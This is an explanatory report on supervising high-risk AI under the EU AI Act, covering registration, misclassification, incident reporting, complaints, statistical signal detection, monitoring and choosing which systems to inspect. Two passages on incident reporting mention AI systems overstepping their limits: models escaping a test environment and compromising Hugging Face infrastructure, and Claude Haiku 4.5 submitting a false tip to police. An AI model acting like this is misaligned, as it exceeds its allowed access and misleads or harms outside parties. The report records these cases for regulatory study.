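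The critics mostly prevailed. Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines* notes that the final deal reversed the plan and kept registration, but with less information required. The European Parliament and Council deleted two of the nine fields: the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of member states where the system is available.

Both deletions make the register less useful for choosing which exemptions to check. An entry will show that a provider relies on, say, the "preparatory task" condition, but not why the provider thinks the condition applies. A national authority will also be unable to tell from the entry whether the product is on sale in its country. The provider must still write down its full assessment before sale and hand it over on request, so the authority can obtain the reasons, but it has to ask each provider separately.

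### A duty to register without a database

In the Euractiv article *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, Henning (2026) reported that the Commission would not open the database until the second half of 2027.

The amending regulation postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, along with most duties attached to them, to December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. It did not postpone the registration duty in Article 49, which is in another section of the same chapter. As Henning points out, this could mean that companies had to register by 2 August 2026, when there was nowhere to do so. A provider could answer that the duty concerns "high-risk" systems and that the article defining them does not apply yet. An authority that fined a company for failing to register in 2026 would probably struggle to defend the fine in court.

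Many older products will never have to appear in the register because unchanged systems that were already on sale are exempt. According to a recital, a provider that lawfully sold even one copy before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without new obligations. In Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, the MEP Sergey Lagodinsky warned that this encourages companies to launch their riskier systems early.

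In 2028, the authority in the running example would have a database no more than about 18 months old. The example treats all 400 systems as covered by the rules. Otherwise, some would be lawfully missing from the register, and the authority would need each product's history to tell which ones.

### Finding systems that nobody registered

An authority can look for systems missing from the register by comparing it with a second list compiled from other sources. No authority has been able to try this with the EU database yet because the database is not open.

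Public procurement records are a good start because a tender or contract often names the product, the supplier and the purpose. But they cover only public buyers, and a hospital's contract for "HR software" may not mention that the software ranks candidates. To cover the private market, an authority could collect the web pages where recruitment software firms describe their products and search them for phrases such as "candidate score" or "automatic shortlist". Company filings can reveal firms that describe their business as recruitment technology, as well as mergers and name changes that explain why a product seems to have vanished.

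Each source also produces false leads, because companies often advertise AI that they may not have. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens observes in its February 2026 report that firms already promote "AI agents" when it is often doubtful whether these are more than existing technology such as chatbots. Sources can also miss systems that the Act covers. The same report cites a warning from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights that seemingly simple automated systems can fall under the Act, and their makers may never use the term AI.

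The authority then has to match the lists. Trade names change and resellers rename products, so it would compare the provider's name, address and web domain as well as the product name, and have a person check the doubtful pairs. If a system remains unmatched, the authority would write to the provider to ask why, since the system may be exempt, withdrawn or registered under another name.

Matching can also give a rough estimate of how many systems are missing from both lists. Suppose the register contains 300 recruitment systems. The authority compiles a second list of 80 from contracts and websites, and finds 60 of them in the register. The register therefore covers 75% of the second list. If it covers the same share of the whole market, the total is:

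300 / 0.75 = 400

The authority can now name 20 unregistered products and has reason to think about 80 more exist. Biologists use the same calculation, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations.

The estimate assumes that registered and unregistered products are equally likely to appear in the second list. This is doubtful, because a small provider that ignores the register may also stay out of public tenders and have a poor website, in which case the true total is above 400. The authority could check the estimate using another list from an unrelated source, such as a survey of employers.

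Public buyers can also help identify unregistered systems. Under Article 26(8), a public authority that finds that a high-risk system is not in the database must not use it and must inform the provider or distributor. The article does not require it to tell the market surveillance authority, so that authority would have to arrange to receive copies of these notices.

### What happened with the Dutch algorithm register

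The Netherlands has a public register of algorithms used by government bodies, but in 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit found that it included only about 5% of the government's AI systems.

The position has improved since then. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, ministries identified 370 algorithms when they took stock for the AI Act. The register held 199 algorithms from ministries and their agencies in the summer of 2025 and 232 at the end of the year. It therefore covered at most 54% of the 370 in summer and 63% at the end of the year, and less if some registered algorithms were not among the 370. These shares cannot be compared with the 5% to measure progress, because the Court of Audit counted a different set of systems.

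Many municipalities had still registered nothing. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also found the algorithms of some large but little-known partnerships between organisations hard to trace.

The number of entries is a poor guide to a register's value, because an organisation can raise its count most easily by registering tools that nobody would object to. Of the algorithms that organisations added or updated between June and December 2025, almost 20% were for secure email or for removing names from documents. Only 15% concerned core municipal work in social services and care, where a mistake can leave someone without support. Some consequential systems did appear, including one that predicts whether young sex offenders will reoffend.

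The Dutch government had promised since 2022 to make registration compulsory, but had not done so by February 2026. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens expects that a legal duty to register would increase the number of entries and improve their quality. Registration in the EU database will be compulsory from the start, so predictions based on the Dutch figures may be too pessimistic. However, companies that want to avoid the cost of compliance have more reason to hide a system than ministries do.

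### When a provider has classified its system wrongly

Some providers will register a system but claim an exemption that does not apply to it. Article 80 of the Act, which the 2026 amendments left unchanged, sets out what a market surveillance authority does in that case.

Suppose a provider registers a product as a "preparatory" tool that extracts skills from CVs. The authority notices that the company's website promises a score from 0 to 100 for each candidate. This matters legally, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's sales materials and statements as well as its instructions and technical documentation. The procedure could then run as follows:

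1. The authority requests the provider's written assessment and compares it with the website.
2. If it has sufficient reason to think that the system is high-risk, it evaluates the classification. Here it would probably conclude that scoring candidates is profiling, which rules out any exemption.
3. It orders the provider to meet the high-risk requirements and can set a deadline. If the product is also in use in other member states, it informs them and the Commission.
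4. If the provider does not comply in time, the authority can fine it and restrict or withdraw the product.

The authority can also fine a provider that deliberately misclassified its system to avoid the requirements. If the provider made an honest mistake, the authority first orders it to correct the classification.

Article 80 requires authorities to base the evaluation on the exemption's conditions and on Commission guidelines, which were due by 2 February 2026. CADE's *EU Commission to delay high risk AI guidance* reported a second missed deadline. According to the vendor Tech Jacks Solutions, a draft was open for comment until 23 June 2026. Without final guidelines, two authorities could reasonably disagree about whether a tool that groups CVs by skill is preparatory.

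### Language models as legal classifiers

A language model can do the first reading of a few hundred assessments and websites, which would take lawyers a long time. Usually, software splits the AI Act into short passages and finds those most similar to a product's description. The model receives the passages and the description, then proposes a classification with the relevant articles. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, makes the model's answer easier to check than one based only on its training.

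The TAI Scan Tool, which Davvetas and colleagues presented in 2025, takes a short description of an AI system from the user. It pre-screens the system, then assesses it and gives its risk level under the Act and the articles that may apply. Its developers built it for organisations to assess their own obligations, not for regulators.

Davvetas and colleagues tested the tool on use-case scenarios and judged the results qualitatively. They report that it predicted the risk levels correctly and retrieved relevant articles. They also observed that it relied largely on comparisons with high-risk systems, which they attribute to how often the Act discusses such systems. This might lead the tool to flag too many harmless products, but a qualitative test cannot measure how often that would happen.

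A regulator would need evidence from a test that uses real documentation from many products, with answers that several lawyers reached independently, and reports errors separately for high-risk and other systems. The test should also include documents from providers who try to make their systems look harmless, for example by writing "supports recruiters" instead of "ranks applicants". A classifier given only the provider's own assessment would tend to repeat the provider's answer.

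Authorities can reduce this problem by giving the model several documents on the same product and asking it to find contradictions, such as the one between the register entry and the website in the example above. The model should quote the passage that supports each point, so that ordinary software can check that the passage exists. This guards against invented evidence. At the end of 2025, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens saw no consistent progress on that fault in new models. A lawyer still has to judge whether the passage supports the conclusion.

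### Why a 90% accurate classifier can be wrong half the time

Suppose an authority has found 5,000 AI systems of all kinds, and 10% of them are high-risk. This share is invented but plausible, because while the Act was being prepared, the European Commission used an estimate that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. The remaining 15% includes systems with only transparency duties.

The authority uses a classifier that is right 90% of the time on each kind of system:

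- Of the 500 high-risk systems, it flags 450 and misses 50.
- Of the 4,500 others, it correctly passes 4,050 and wrongly flags 450.

The classifier flags 900 systems, but only half of them are high-risk, so its precision (the share of flagged systems that are high-risk) is 50%. Precision is this low even though the classifier misclassifies only a small share of systems, because systems that are not high-risk outnumber high-risk ones nine to one.

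Overall accuracy is therefore a misleading figure. A program that labelled every system "not high-risk" would also be right 90% of the time here, and it would find nothing. A supplier should have to state the two error rates separately, because they have very different effects on the result:

| Right on high-risk systems | Right on other systems | Flagged | Precision | High-risk systems missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
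| 90% | 90% | 900 | 50% | 50 |
| 98% | 90% | 940 | 52% | 10 |
| 90% | 98% | 540 | 83% | 50 |

Better recognition of high-risk systems reduces the number missed by 40 but hardly changes the precision. Wrongly flagging fewer of the other systems shortens the list by 360 but leaves the same 50 high-risk systems undetected. The first improvement is worth more to an authority that is mainly worried about missing high-risk systems, and the second to one that is mainly short of staff.

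The authority can also narrow the search before it uses the classifier. If it first selects 600 products made for fields in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and half of these are high-risk, the original classifier flags 300, 270 of them correctly. Precision rises to 90%, but the search misses any high-risk systems outside the selection.

The authority has to examine some of the systems the classifier passed to learn how many high-risk ones it missed. If lawyers read only the flagged files, they will find every false alarm but no missed systems, and the classifier will look more thorough than it is. In the first example, the classifier passed 4,100 systems, 50 of which are high-risk, so a random sample of 400 would contain about five high-risk systems.

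Whether 50% precision is acceptable depends on what the authority does with the flagged files. If a lawyer spends half an hour on each of the 900 files, the review takes 450 hours, and half of that time is spent on correctly flagged files. If the authority instead automatically sent each provider a letter accusing it of misclassification, it would falsely accuse 450 companies.

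## Learning of harm from incident reports, complaints and monitoring

A register can show an authority that a CV-sorting tool is on the market, but not whether the tool has harmed anyone. For that, the authority relies mainly on reports from providers and employers, complaints from applicants, and the press. Discrimination in recruitment is hard to detect through any of these sources, because a rejected applicant rarely knows how the software treated anyone else.

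### The duty to report serious incidents

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke marked up, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
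- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act sets no minimum size for a breach of fundamental rights, so, on a literal reading, it would be enough for a system to reject one applicant because of her sex. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) proposes a much higher threshold. The breach would have to interfere significantly, and "on a large scale", with rights under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Commission argues that authorities would otherwise receive a flow of reports that need no action from them. Its examples of reportable breaches include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender.

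The draft does not put a number on "large scale". In the earlier example, about 200 applicants a year lost an interview because a sorter marked down parental leave, while a smaller product with the same fault affected fewer than one a year. The sorter's provider could argue either way about whether it has to report, but the smaller product's provider would probably never have to, even if fifty small products shared the fault. The filter spares the authority trivial reports, but it also removes small reports that the authority might have combined to identify a common fault.

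The system must also have caused the harm, at least in part. Under the draft, this condition is met if the harm would probably not have happened without the incident, even if a person took the final decision. For example, if a system that sorts job applicants rejects well-qualified women and the employer looks only at the applicants who pass, the system has indirectly caused the harm. Harm from reasonably foreseeable misuse counts, but harm from a user's unexpected errors does not.

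The duty to report incidents does not cover near misses. If a recruiter notices a fault in how an AI system ranks applicants and corrects the ranking before anyone loses an interview, nobody has to tell the authority, even though the same fault may exist at another employer where nobody checks.

### Deadlines and recipients

The time limits run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

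| Event | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

These are maximum time limits. A provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and it can send an incomplete report first and the rest later.

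A "widespread infringement" is, roughly, a breach that harms people's collective interests in several member states. One version of the definition covers the same unlawful practice by the same operator in at least three countries at once. The European Commission says the breach must also qualify as a serious incident. A discriminatory CV sorter may well meet both conditions, because a provider usually sells the same software everywhere. The provider would then have two days to report instead of fifteen.

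Employers will often notice a problem before the provider does. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority. Under the draft, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over its reporting duties.

The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must inform the authority before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's examples include updating software, overwriting training data and modifying log files. This rule matters more for software than for physical products such as ladders, because a provider could retrain a CV sorter overnight and leave inspectors unable to examine the version that caused the harm.

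The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures. It must notify the Commission immediately and, if the incident concerns fundamental rights, inform the national bodies that protect them.

Many incident reports will go to a body other than the regulator in the country where the harm occurred. Providers under the AI Office's supervision report to the Office, which forwards the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a product harms applicants in Portugal and the provider's representative is in Ireland, the Office forwards the report to the Irish authority, not the Portuguese one.

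Under the AI Act, providers with equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws need to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The Commission interprets this exception as covering AI in the supply of electricity, gas and water, and many financial firms. If that interpretation stands, the two-day deadline for reporting infrastructure failures will rarely matter, because most of those reports will go to cybersecurity or sector authorities. Medical devices have a similar exception. Article 73 does not cover cars and aircraft, and the 2026 amendment also removed machinery, although the Commission must write matching rules into machinery law by August 2028. An authority that relied only on the incident reports it receives could therefore underestimate how often AI injures people.

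General-purpose models have separate rules. Providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) considers the incident reportable under the Act but warns that future ones may not be. In November, Uuk reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic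 about safety incidents.

### What the reporting form leaves out

The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* is a draft form for providers of high-risk systems. Providers enter the dates, the type of harm, the system's number in the EU database and its software version. They describe in free text what went wrong, the effects and the likely cause, and later add their conclusions and say whether their risk assessment is still adequate. They also list any other laws under which they have reported the same incident, which helps authorities avoid counting it twice.

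Some fields on the form, such as those for serial and batch numbers, suit physical goods better than software. More importantly, the form has no field for the number of decisions the system made, so the authority can count incidents but cannot calculate the share of decisions that led to one.

The form has a field for the estimated number of "users affected". In recruitment, the user is normally the recruiter, not the applicant who loses an interview. Two providers acting in good faith might therefore count different people. One might enter 3 for the recruiters at one employer, and another might enter 200 for the rejected candidates.

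The form also has no field for the general-purpose model the product runs on. If five CV sorters run on the same model and all begin to mark down foreign degrees after the model is updated, the authority would receive five separate reports. It would see the connection only if the providers happened to mention the model in their descriptions. An authority can ask for all these details in a follow-up letter, but asking every provider the same short list of extra questions would produce more comparable answers.

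### When the duty starts

The 2026 amendment left the start date of the Article 73 duty open to dispute, as it did for registration. Article 73 is outside the sections that the amendment postponed, and on that basis the duty has applied since 2 August 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*.

The duty to report incidents falls on providers of "high-risk" systems, and the rules for those systems do not apply yet. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a web page by the Latvian central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the start date for incident reporting and the other high-risk rules as December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The law firm Pinsent Masons also counted incident reporting among the high-risk rules that legislators were postponing.

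The later dates are probably safer for an authority to plan with, because a fine for failing to report would face the same legal objection as a fine for failing to register. The deployer's duty to pass on incidents is in a postponed section, so on either reading employers have no such duty until December 2027.

The exemption for unchanged older products creates a more lasting gap, because it seems to cover the duty to report incidents under Article 73 as well. If a provider never redesigns a CV sorter from 2026, the tool could still be harming applicants in 2030 without the provider having to report it, unless the tool is intended for public authorities. When the authority compares products, it has to check whether the providers of those with no reported incidents had a duty to report.

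The guidance is not final. The Act required it by 2 August 2025, but the European Commission published only a draft, on 26 September 2025, and took comments until 7 November. The Commission listed the guidance as still under preparation when it proposed the amendment, and Latvijas Banka still called it a draft after the amendment. The draft is also outdated, since it treats machinery as subject to Article 73, and it has several blank spaces where examples should go.

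### Complaints

Article 85 lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act complain to the market surveillance authority. Complaints need not meet any threshold of harm, so a single rejected applicant can file one. The authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance and handle them under its own procedures, but the article gives the complainant no right to a decision.

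Article 85 is also outside the postponed sections, so people can already complain about banned practices or a chatbot that poses as a human, if their country has an authority to receive the complaint. Where the AI Office is the supervisor, the amending regulation lets it demand information and inspect premises after a complaint, even before it opens an investigation.

Complaints reach the authority without passing through the provider, so they are a useful check on incident reports. But they cover only a small and unrepresentative part of the harm. Suppose hiring software causes 200 applicants a year to lose an interview because they took parental leave. If one in ten suspects the software and one in ten of those complains, the authority receives two complaints a year. Both are likely to come from people who know their rights and have time to write.

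A job applicant knows the employer's name but rarely the name of the software that sorted the applications. The EU database does not list private companies that use high-risk systems, so the authority has to ask the employer which product it used. A complaint about a hospital and another about a supermarket may look unrelated until both employers name the same product. An authority that files complaints only by employer would miss the connection.

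Complaint counts can overstate a problem when a trade union or campaign group sends the same letter thirty times. The authority should keep all thirty letters, since each may describe a different person's experience, but it should count the faults and the people affected separately from the letters.

### Databases built from news reports

Two public collections record AI harm worldwide, and neither depends on the AI Act. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an AI incidents monitor. Its software searches for news articles that seem to concern AI harm, classifies them and groups those about the same event. For the AI Incident Database, members of the public submit published reports, and editors decide whether each one describes a new incident or adds to an existing entry.

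The OECD separates an AI incident, which causes actual harm, from an AI hazard, which could cause harm. Its definition of an incident is wider than the Act's "serious incident" because it includes lesser injuries and breaches of labour and intellectual property rights. The OECD's monitor can therefore include near misses that providers do not have to report under Article 73, if journalists write about them.

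| Source | How an event gets in | Who classifies it | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 reports | The provider or deployer reports it | The provider, then the authority | Harm the provider has not noticed, small breaches, near misses, older products |
| Article 85 complaints | A person or organisation complains | The authority | Harm that victims cannot see or do not connect with AI |
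| OECD monitor | Software finds a news article | Mostly software | Events without press coverage |
| AI Incident Database | Someone submits a published report | Mostly human editors | Events without a published report or a willing submitter |

A news-based incident collection will record within days that a chatbot insulted a celebrity, but it may never record that a screening tool quietly rejects nurses with foreign diplomas. If entries double in a year, the cause could be more harm, more AI use or more journalists covering the subject, and regulators cannot tell which from the count alone.

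Software can cover far more articles than editors can, but may mistake a warning about a possible harm for a report of actual harm. Editors understand context better, but work more slowly and can disagree about categories. In UNESCO's *Pathways on Capacity Building for AI Supervisory Authorities* (2025), Kevin Zandermann of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, writes that the AI Incident Database had catalogued more than 900 cases. He cites an analysis that found the database's difficulties included ambiguous categories and incomplete reporting.

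Collections of news reports are still useful to a national authority, especially before compulsory reporting begins. They cover old products and foreign markets, and the authority can learn from them what kinds of fault to look for. If reporters in another country find that a video-interview tool gives lower scores to people with a speech impairment, the authority can check whether the tool is sold in its own country. It should not rank providers by how often they appear in the news.

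The OECD has also tried to make records from different countries comparable. Its *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) contains 29 criteria for describing an event, including the harm, who suffered it, the economic sector, and the system's data, model and task. With common categories, a Dutch and an Italian authority could combine their cases of discrimination in recruitment without rereading every file. The European Commission wants incident reporting under the Act to match the OECD's framework wherever possible, but its draft form collects much of this information as free text, which someone would have to sort into categories before comparing cases.

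### Looking for an unusual share of one kind of harm

Drug regulators have long worked with reports that lack a denominator. Doctors report suspected side effects, but the regulator often does not know how many patients took the drug. One common answer is the proportional reporting ratio, which compares the mix of reports about one drug with the mix about all others:

PRR = (a / n) / (c / m)

Here a is the number of reports about the drug that mention a particular side effect, and n is the total number of reports about that drug; c and m are the corresponding numbers for all other drugs.

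The method also applies to AI systems. For example, the authority might have 20 reports about one CV sorter, 8 of which concern discrimination, and 400 reports about all other recruitment systems, 40 of which concern discrimination. The shares are 40% and 10%, so the ratio is 0.4 / 0.1 = 4. Discrimination makes up four times as large a share of the reports about this sorter as of those about the other systems.

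Drug safety reviewers commonly use a rule of thumb that a ratio of at least 2 is worth a closer look if there are three or more cases and chance is an unlikely explanation. This example meets these criteria, but the ratio is imprecise because there are only 8 cases. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.2 to 7.4.

The ratio depends partly on how many reports concern other problems and does not account for how many applicants the sorter processed, so it does not mean that the sorter discriminates four times as often. If a series of crashes in the same product led to 60 more reports, its discrimination share would fall to 8 out of 80, or 10%, and its ratio to 1, even though nothing had improved for applicants. Conversely, a very reliable product may get a high ratio because people have little else to report about it.

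Publicity can also create a signal. After a newspaper alleges that one tool for sorting applicants is sexist, applicants who would otherwise have stayed silent may complain about that tool but not others. And if most products on the market share a fault, perhaps because they use the same model, each will look normal compared with the rest. A ratio near 1 therefore doesn't show that a product is free of faults.

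An authority that calculates ratios for 400 systems and ten kinds of harm makes 4,000 comparisons, and some will look alarming by chance. The sensible response to a high ratio is to read the reports behind it. Eight reports about different applicants with the same gap in their CVs would give the authority something to test, but eight copies of one complaint would not.

### Why the product with more reports may be safer

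An authority that knows how many decisions each system makes can calculate rates. In this invented case, product A has four times as many incident reports as product B:

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 12 | 3 |
| Decisions | 3,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Reports per million decisions | 4 | 15 |
| Share of incidents that the provider reports | 80% | 20% |
| Estimated incidents | 15 | 15 |
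| Estimated incidents per million decisions | 5 | 75 |

Provider A has more reports in total, but provider B has almost four times as many per decision. After correction for unreported incidents, B's rate is fifteen times A's. An authority that inspected the provider with the most reports would visit A, which monitors its product carefully and reports most of the incidents it finds.

If each report makes an inspection more likely, providers have a reason to count fewer incidents as "large scale" and report less. This is one difficulty with using past incidents to predict where inspectors will find problems.

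The number of decisions is fairly easy to obtain, because providers and employers can usually count the applications a sorter processed. The share of incidents that a provider reports is much harder to estimate. The authority could collect incidents from other sources, such as complaints and court cases, and check how many of them the provider had reported. If provider B had reported 2 out of 10, the estimate would be 20%.

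Ten cases give only a rough estimate of that share. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%, which would put B's true rate between about 27 and 600 incidents per million decisions. Chance variation in the three reports adds further uncertainty. Even 27 is well above A's 5, so the authority would have reason to look at B first, but it should not publish "75 per million" as a measured rate.

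The ten known cases may also be unrepresentative. Incidents that led to a lawsuit are probably more visible to the provider than incidents nobody complained about. If so, B reports less than 20% of the total.

### Crash reports and miles driven

In US vehicle safety, both the harm and the exposure are unusually well known. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered companies with automated driving systems or advanced driver assistance to report certain crashes, and has published the data. The agency warns that it does not adjust the counts for the number of vehicles or the miles they travel.

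The agency also cautions that manufacturers learn of crashes in different ways. Some receive crash data from their cars automatically, while others may hear of a crash only if a customer complains. The first group will report more crashes even if its cars are no more dangerous.

Crash rates per mile allow a fairer comparison. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports an analysis by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities. In that analysis, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance.

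Waymo made the comparison itself and has a commercial interest in the result. Outsiders can check the crashes against federal reports more easily than they can check the number of miles driven. The result also depends heavily on which miles are treated as "comparable". A mile in a dense city centre is more dangerous than one on an empty suburban road, so a fair benchmark has to match the places where the taxis drive.

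Comparisons that don't correct for under-reporting could underestimate the safety of driverless cars relative to human drivers. Driverless cars' sensors record nearly every collision, whereas people do not report all of theirs. If police records missed a third of human injury crashes, 100 recorded crashes would represent 150 real ones, and 18 driverless-car crashes would be 88% fewer rather than 82% fewer.

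For a CV sorter, the closest equivalent to a mile driven is an application processed, but applications vary as much as roads do. A sorter that shortlists 5 people out of 500 has many more chances to reject a suitable applicant than one that removes 5 people from a list of 50. The authority would need to compare products that do similar jobs, or at least separate hard selection tasks from easy ones. The authority also has no equivalent of a crash sensor, because the log records fair and unfair rejections in the same way.

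### A false tip that went unnoticed for two months

In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, 2026). The tip was one of several unintended actions on real websites that Anthropic later disclosed from its evaluations and internal use. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

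The police website had marked the tip as spam, so the direct harm was apparently small. But during the two-month delay, the police had no reason to look for other tips from the same source, and operators of other public websites had no warning that a model might submit false information to them. If investigators had taken the tip seriously, they could have spent those two months on a lead that the model had made up.

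A deadline like the one in Article 73 would not have solved this. The deadline starts when the company becomes aware of the incident, so a company that notices after two months and reports the next day is on time. The tip would also probably have fallen below the Act's threshold of harm. Shorter deadlines reduce only the delay between noticing an incident and reporting it. To reduce the delay before the company notices, someone has to monitor what the system does.

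### Continuous monitoring

Zandermann's contribution to the UNESCO volume is a plan for regulators to do some of that looking themselves. He calls it the OBSERVE framework, after its seven parts:

- **Observatory units**: specialist teams inside the regulator that interpret the data and can trigger investigations.
- **Behavioural monitoring**: a regular or continuous flow of operating data from AI systems to the regulator.
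- **Stakeholder networks**: outside experts who explain what the results mean in, say, a hospital or a bank.
- **Evidence libraries**: records of past failures, the regulator's responses and the outcomes.
- **Responsive frameworks**: rules that the regulator can adapt, in place of fixed checklists.
- **Values integration**: a place for fairness, accountability and proportionality in the regulator's daily work.
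- **Early-warning systems**: scenario planning and the exchange of information across borders.

Monitoring would change a regulator's work the most. High-risk systems would send measurements to the regulator, which would look for signs of unfair outcomes, falling reliability, manipulation or wider risks to a market. For a CV sorter, the measurements could include the share of men and women it shortlists. If the women's share fell sharply after a software update, the regulator could ask the provider about it that month, without waiting for a complaint.

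OBSERVE is a proposal, and Zandermann presents no results from a regulator that has tried the whole framework. The AI Act requires less than OBSERVE proposes. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform, but not to send it to the regulator continuously. A market surveillance authority could start by using its existing powers to ask selected providers for their monitoring results.

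Zandermann sees separating real signals from noise as the main challenge. If each of the 400 recruitment systems sends five measures a month, the authority checks 400 × 5 × 12 = 24,000 values a year. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it gets 240 false alarms a year, or 20 a month.

The false alarms would not all come from a few providers. Each system goes through 60 checks a year, and with a 1% chance of a false alarm at each check, even a faultless system has a 45% chance (1 − 0.99⁶⁰) of at least one. Suppose ten systems develop a real fault during the year and the monitor catches eight. The authority would then have 248 alarms, of which about 3% are real. Someone must look into the other 240, and an authority that can carry out 20 inspections a year cannot inspect them all.

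One remedy is to act only if a measure is abnormal for two months in a row. If false alarms were independent from month to month, this would reduce them from 240 to about two a year. In practice the reduction would be smaller, because a harmless cause may last more than a month. For example, a sorter that processes graduate applications every autumn could look abnormal in both September and October. The authority would also learn of a real fault a month later, and in that month a large product might process tens of thousands of applications. For a measure linked to severe harm, the authority may do better to accept more false alarms and send the provider a short question after the first abnormal month.

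Measuring whether a sorter treats ethnic groups equally requires knowing the applicants' ethnicity. The amended Act lets providers use such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only under strict conditions, one of which forbids passing the data to other parties. The authority would therefore probably receive only the provider's totals. It could see reported shortlisting rates of 12% and 11%, but it could not recalculate them from the applicants' records or tell whether the provider had left out its worst-performing customer.

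## Choosing which AI systems to inspect

With a register, incident reports and complaints, the authority in the running example knows something about most of its 400 recruitment systems. It still has to choose the 20 that it will inspect this year. EU market surveillance law offers some guidance. Article 11 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, in the European Union's 2024 text, requires authorities to take five factors into account when they decide what to check:

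- the possible hazards and breaches associated with a product and, where known, how common they are on the market;
- the activities under the company's control;
- the company's past breaches;
- risk profiles from the authorities that check goods entering the EU, if relevant;
- complaints and other information, for example from the media or other authorities.

Border checks will rarely reveal anything about software that customers use over the internet, but the other four factors in Article 11 all apply to a CV sorter. The article does not give the factors any weights. An authority can have its experts assign points to each factor, or it can use a targeting model, which derives the weights statistically from past inspection results.

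### Points set by experts

This invented points system compares two of the 400 systems:

| Factor | Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible harm | 4 points if the system rejects applicants without human review, otherwise 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Provider's activities | 2 points if the provider replaced the underlying model in the past year | 2 | 0 |
| Past record | 3 points for a confirmed breach in the past five years | 0 | 3 |
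| Complaints | 2 points for independent complaints about the same fault | 0 | 2 |
| Total | | 6 | 7 |

System B ranks higher. If the experts had doubled the points for possible harm, A would rank higher, with 10 points to B's 9. The order depends on the experts' judgment, and the authority cannot check whether their weights are good until it has inspected a fair number of systems.

The two zeros in system A's column are also ambiguous, because its provider may have a clean record or may never have had an inspection. If a points system scores both cases the same, inspectors will keep returning to companies the authority already knows.

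The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces, partly addresses this problem. According to Claims Journal (2025), its main programme of planned inspections outside construction selects workplaces with high or rising injury rates. It can also select workplaces whose reported rates are well below their industry's average, and those that did not submit their figures. An AI authority could likewise raise the risk score of a provider whose product processes millions of applications with no reported incidents.

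A regulator can use the score to decide how closely to examine a system, with inspection as only one of the options. *Data-Driven Supervision and the Reduction of Supervisory Burden* (Gentilini, 2026) sets out a framework for financial supervisors in which a firm's score reflects how severe a problem is, how long it has lasted, how much is at stake and how uncertain the data are. Firms with high scores get intensive supervision, those with medium scores get extra desk-based analysis, and the rest get routine monitoring. Supervisors set the thresholds partly by how many cases their staff can handle. In the running example, the authority could inspect the 20 systems with the highest scores, ask the providers of the next 60 for their test results and only monitor the other 320.

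A points system has considerable advantages for a new authority. It needs no data from past inspections, and staff can explain the result to a provider that asks why it was selected.

### How a targeting model learns from past inspections

Chicago's health department has used a targeting model since 2015 to decide which restaurants to inspect first. The city published the code and data, which Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic (2019), in *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model*, examined independently. The model shows the usual steps:

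1. **Inputs.** The developers chose 16 facts about each restaurant and its surroundings, including violations at the last inspection, the time since then, licences and nearby burglaries.
2. **Outcome to predict.** They chose whether an inspector would find at least one "critical" violation, such as food kept at an unsafe temperature.
3. **Training.** They fitted the model to 17,075 inspections from September 2011 to April 2014. Fitting means finding the weights that make the predictions agree best with the recorded results.
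4. **Ranking.** The model gives each restaurant a probability of a critical violation, and the department uses these to help plan its schedule.
5. **Cut-off.** Chicago needs none, because inspectors visit every restaurant sooner or later. An authority with 20 inspections would draw a line below the 20th system.

The model is a logistic regression, which calculates the probability p as follows:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

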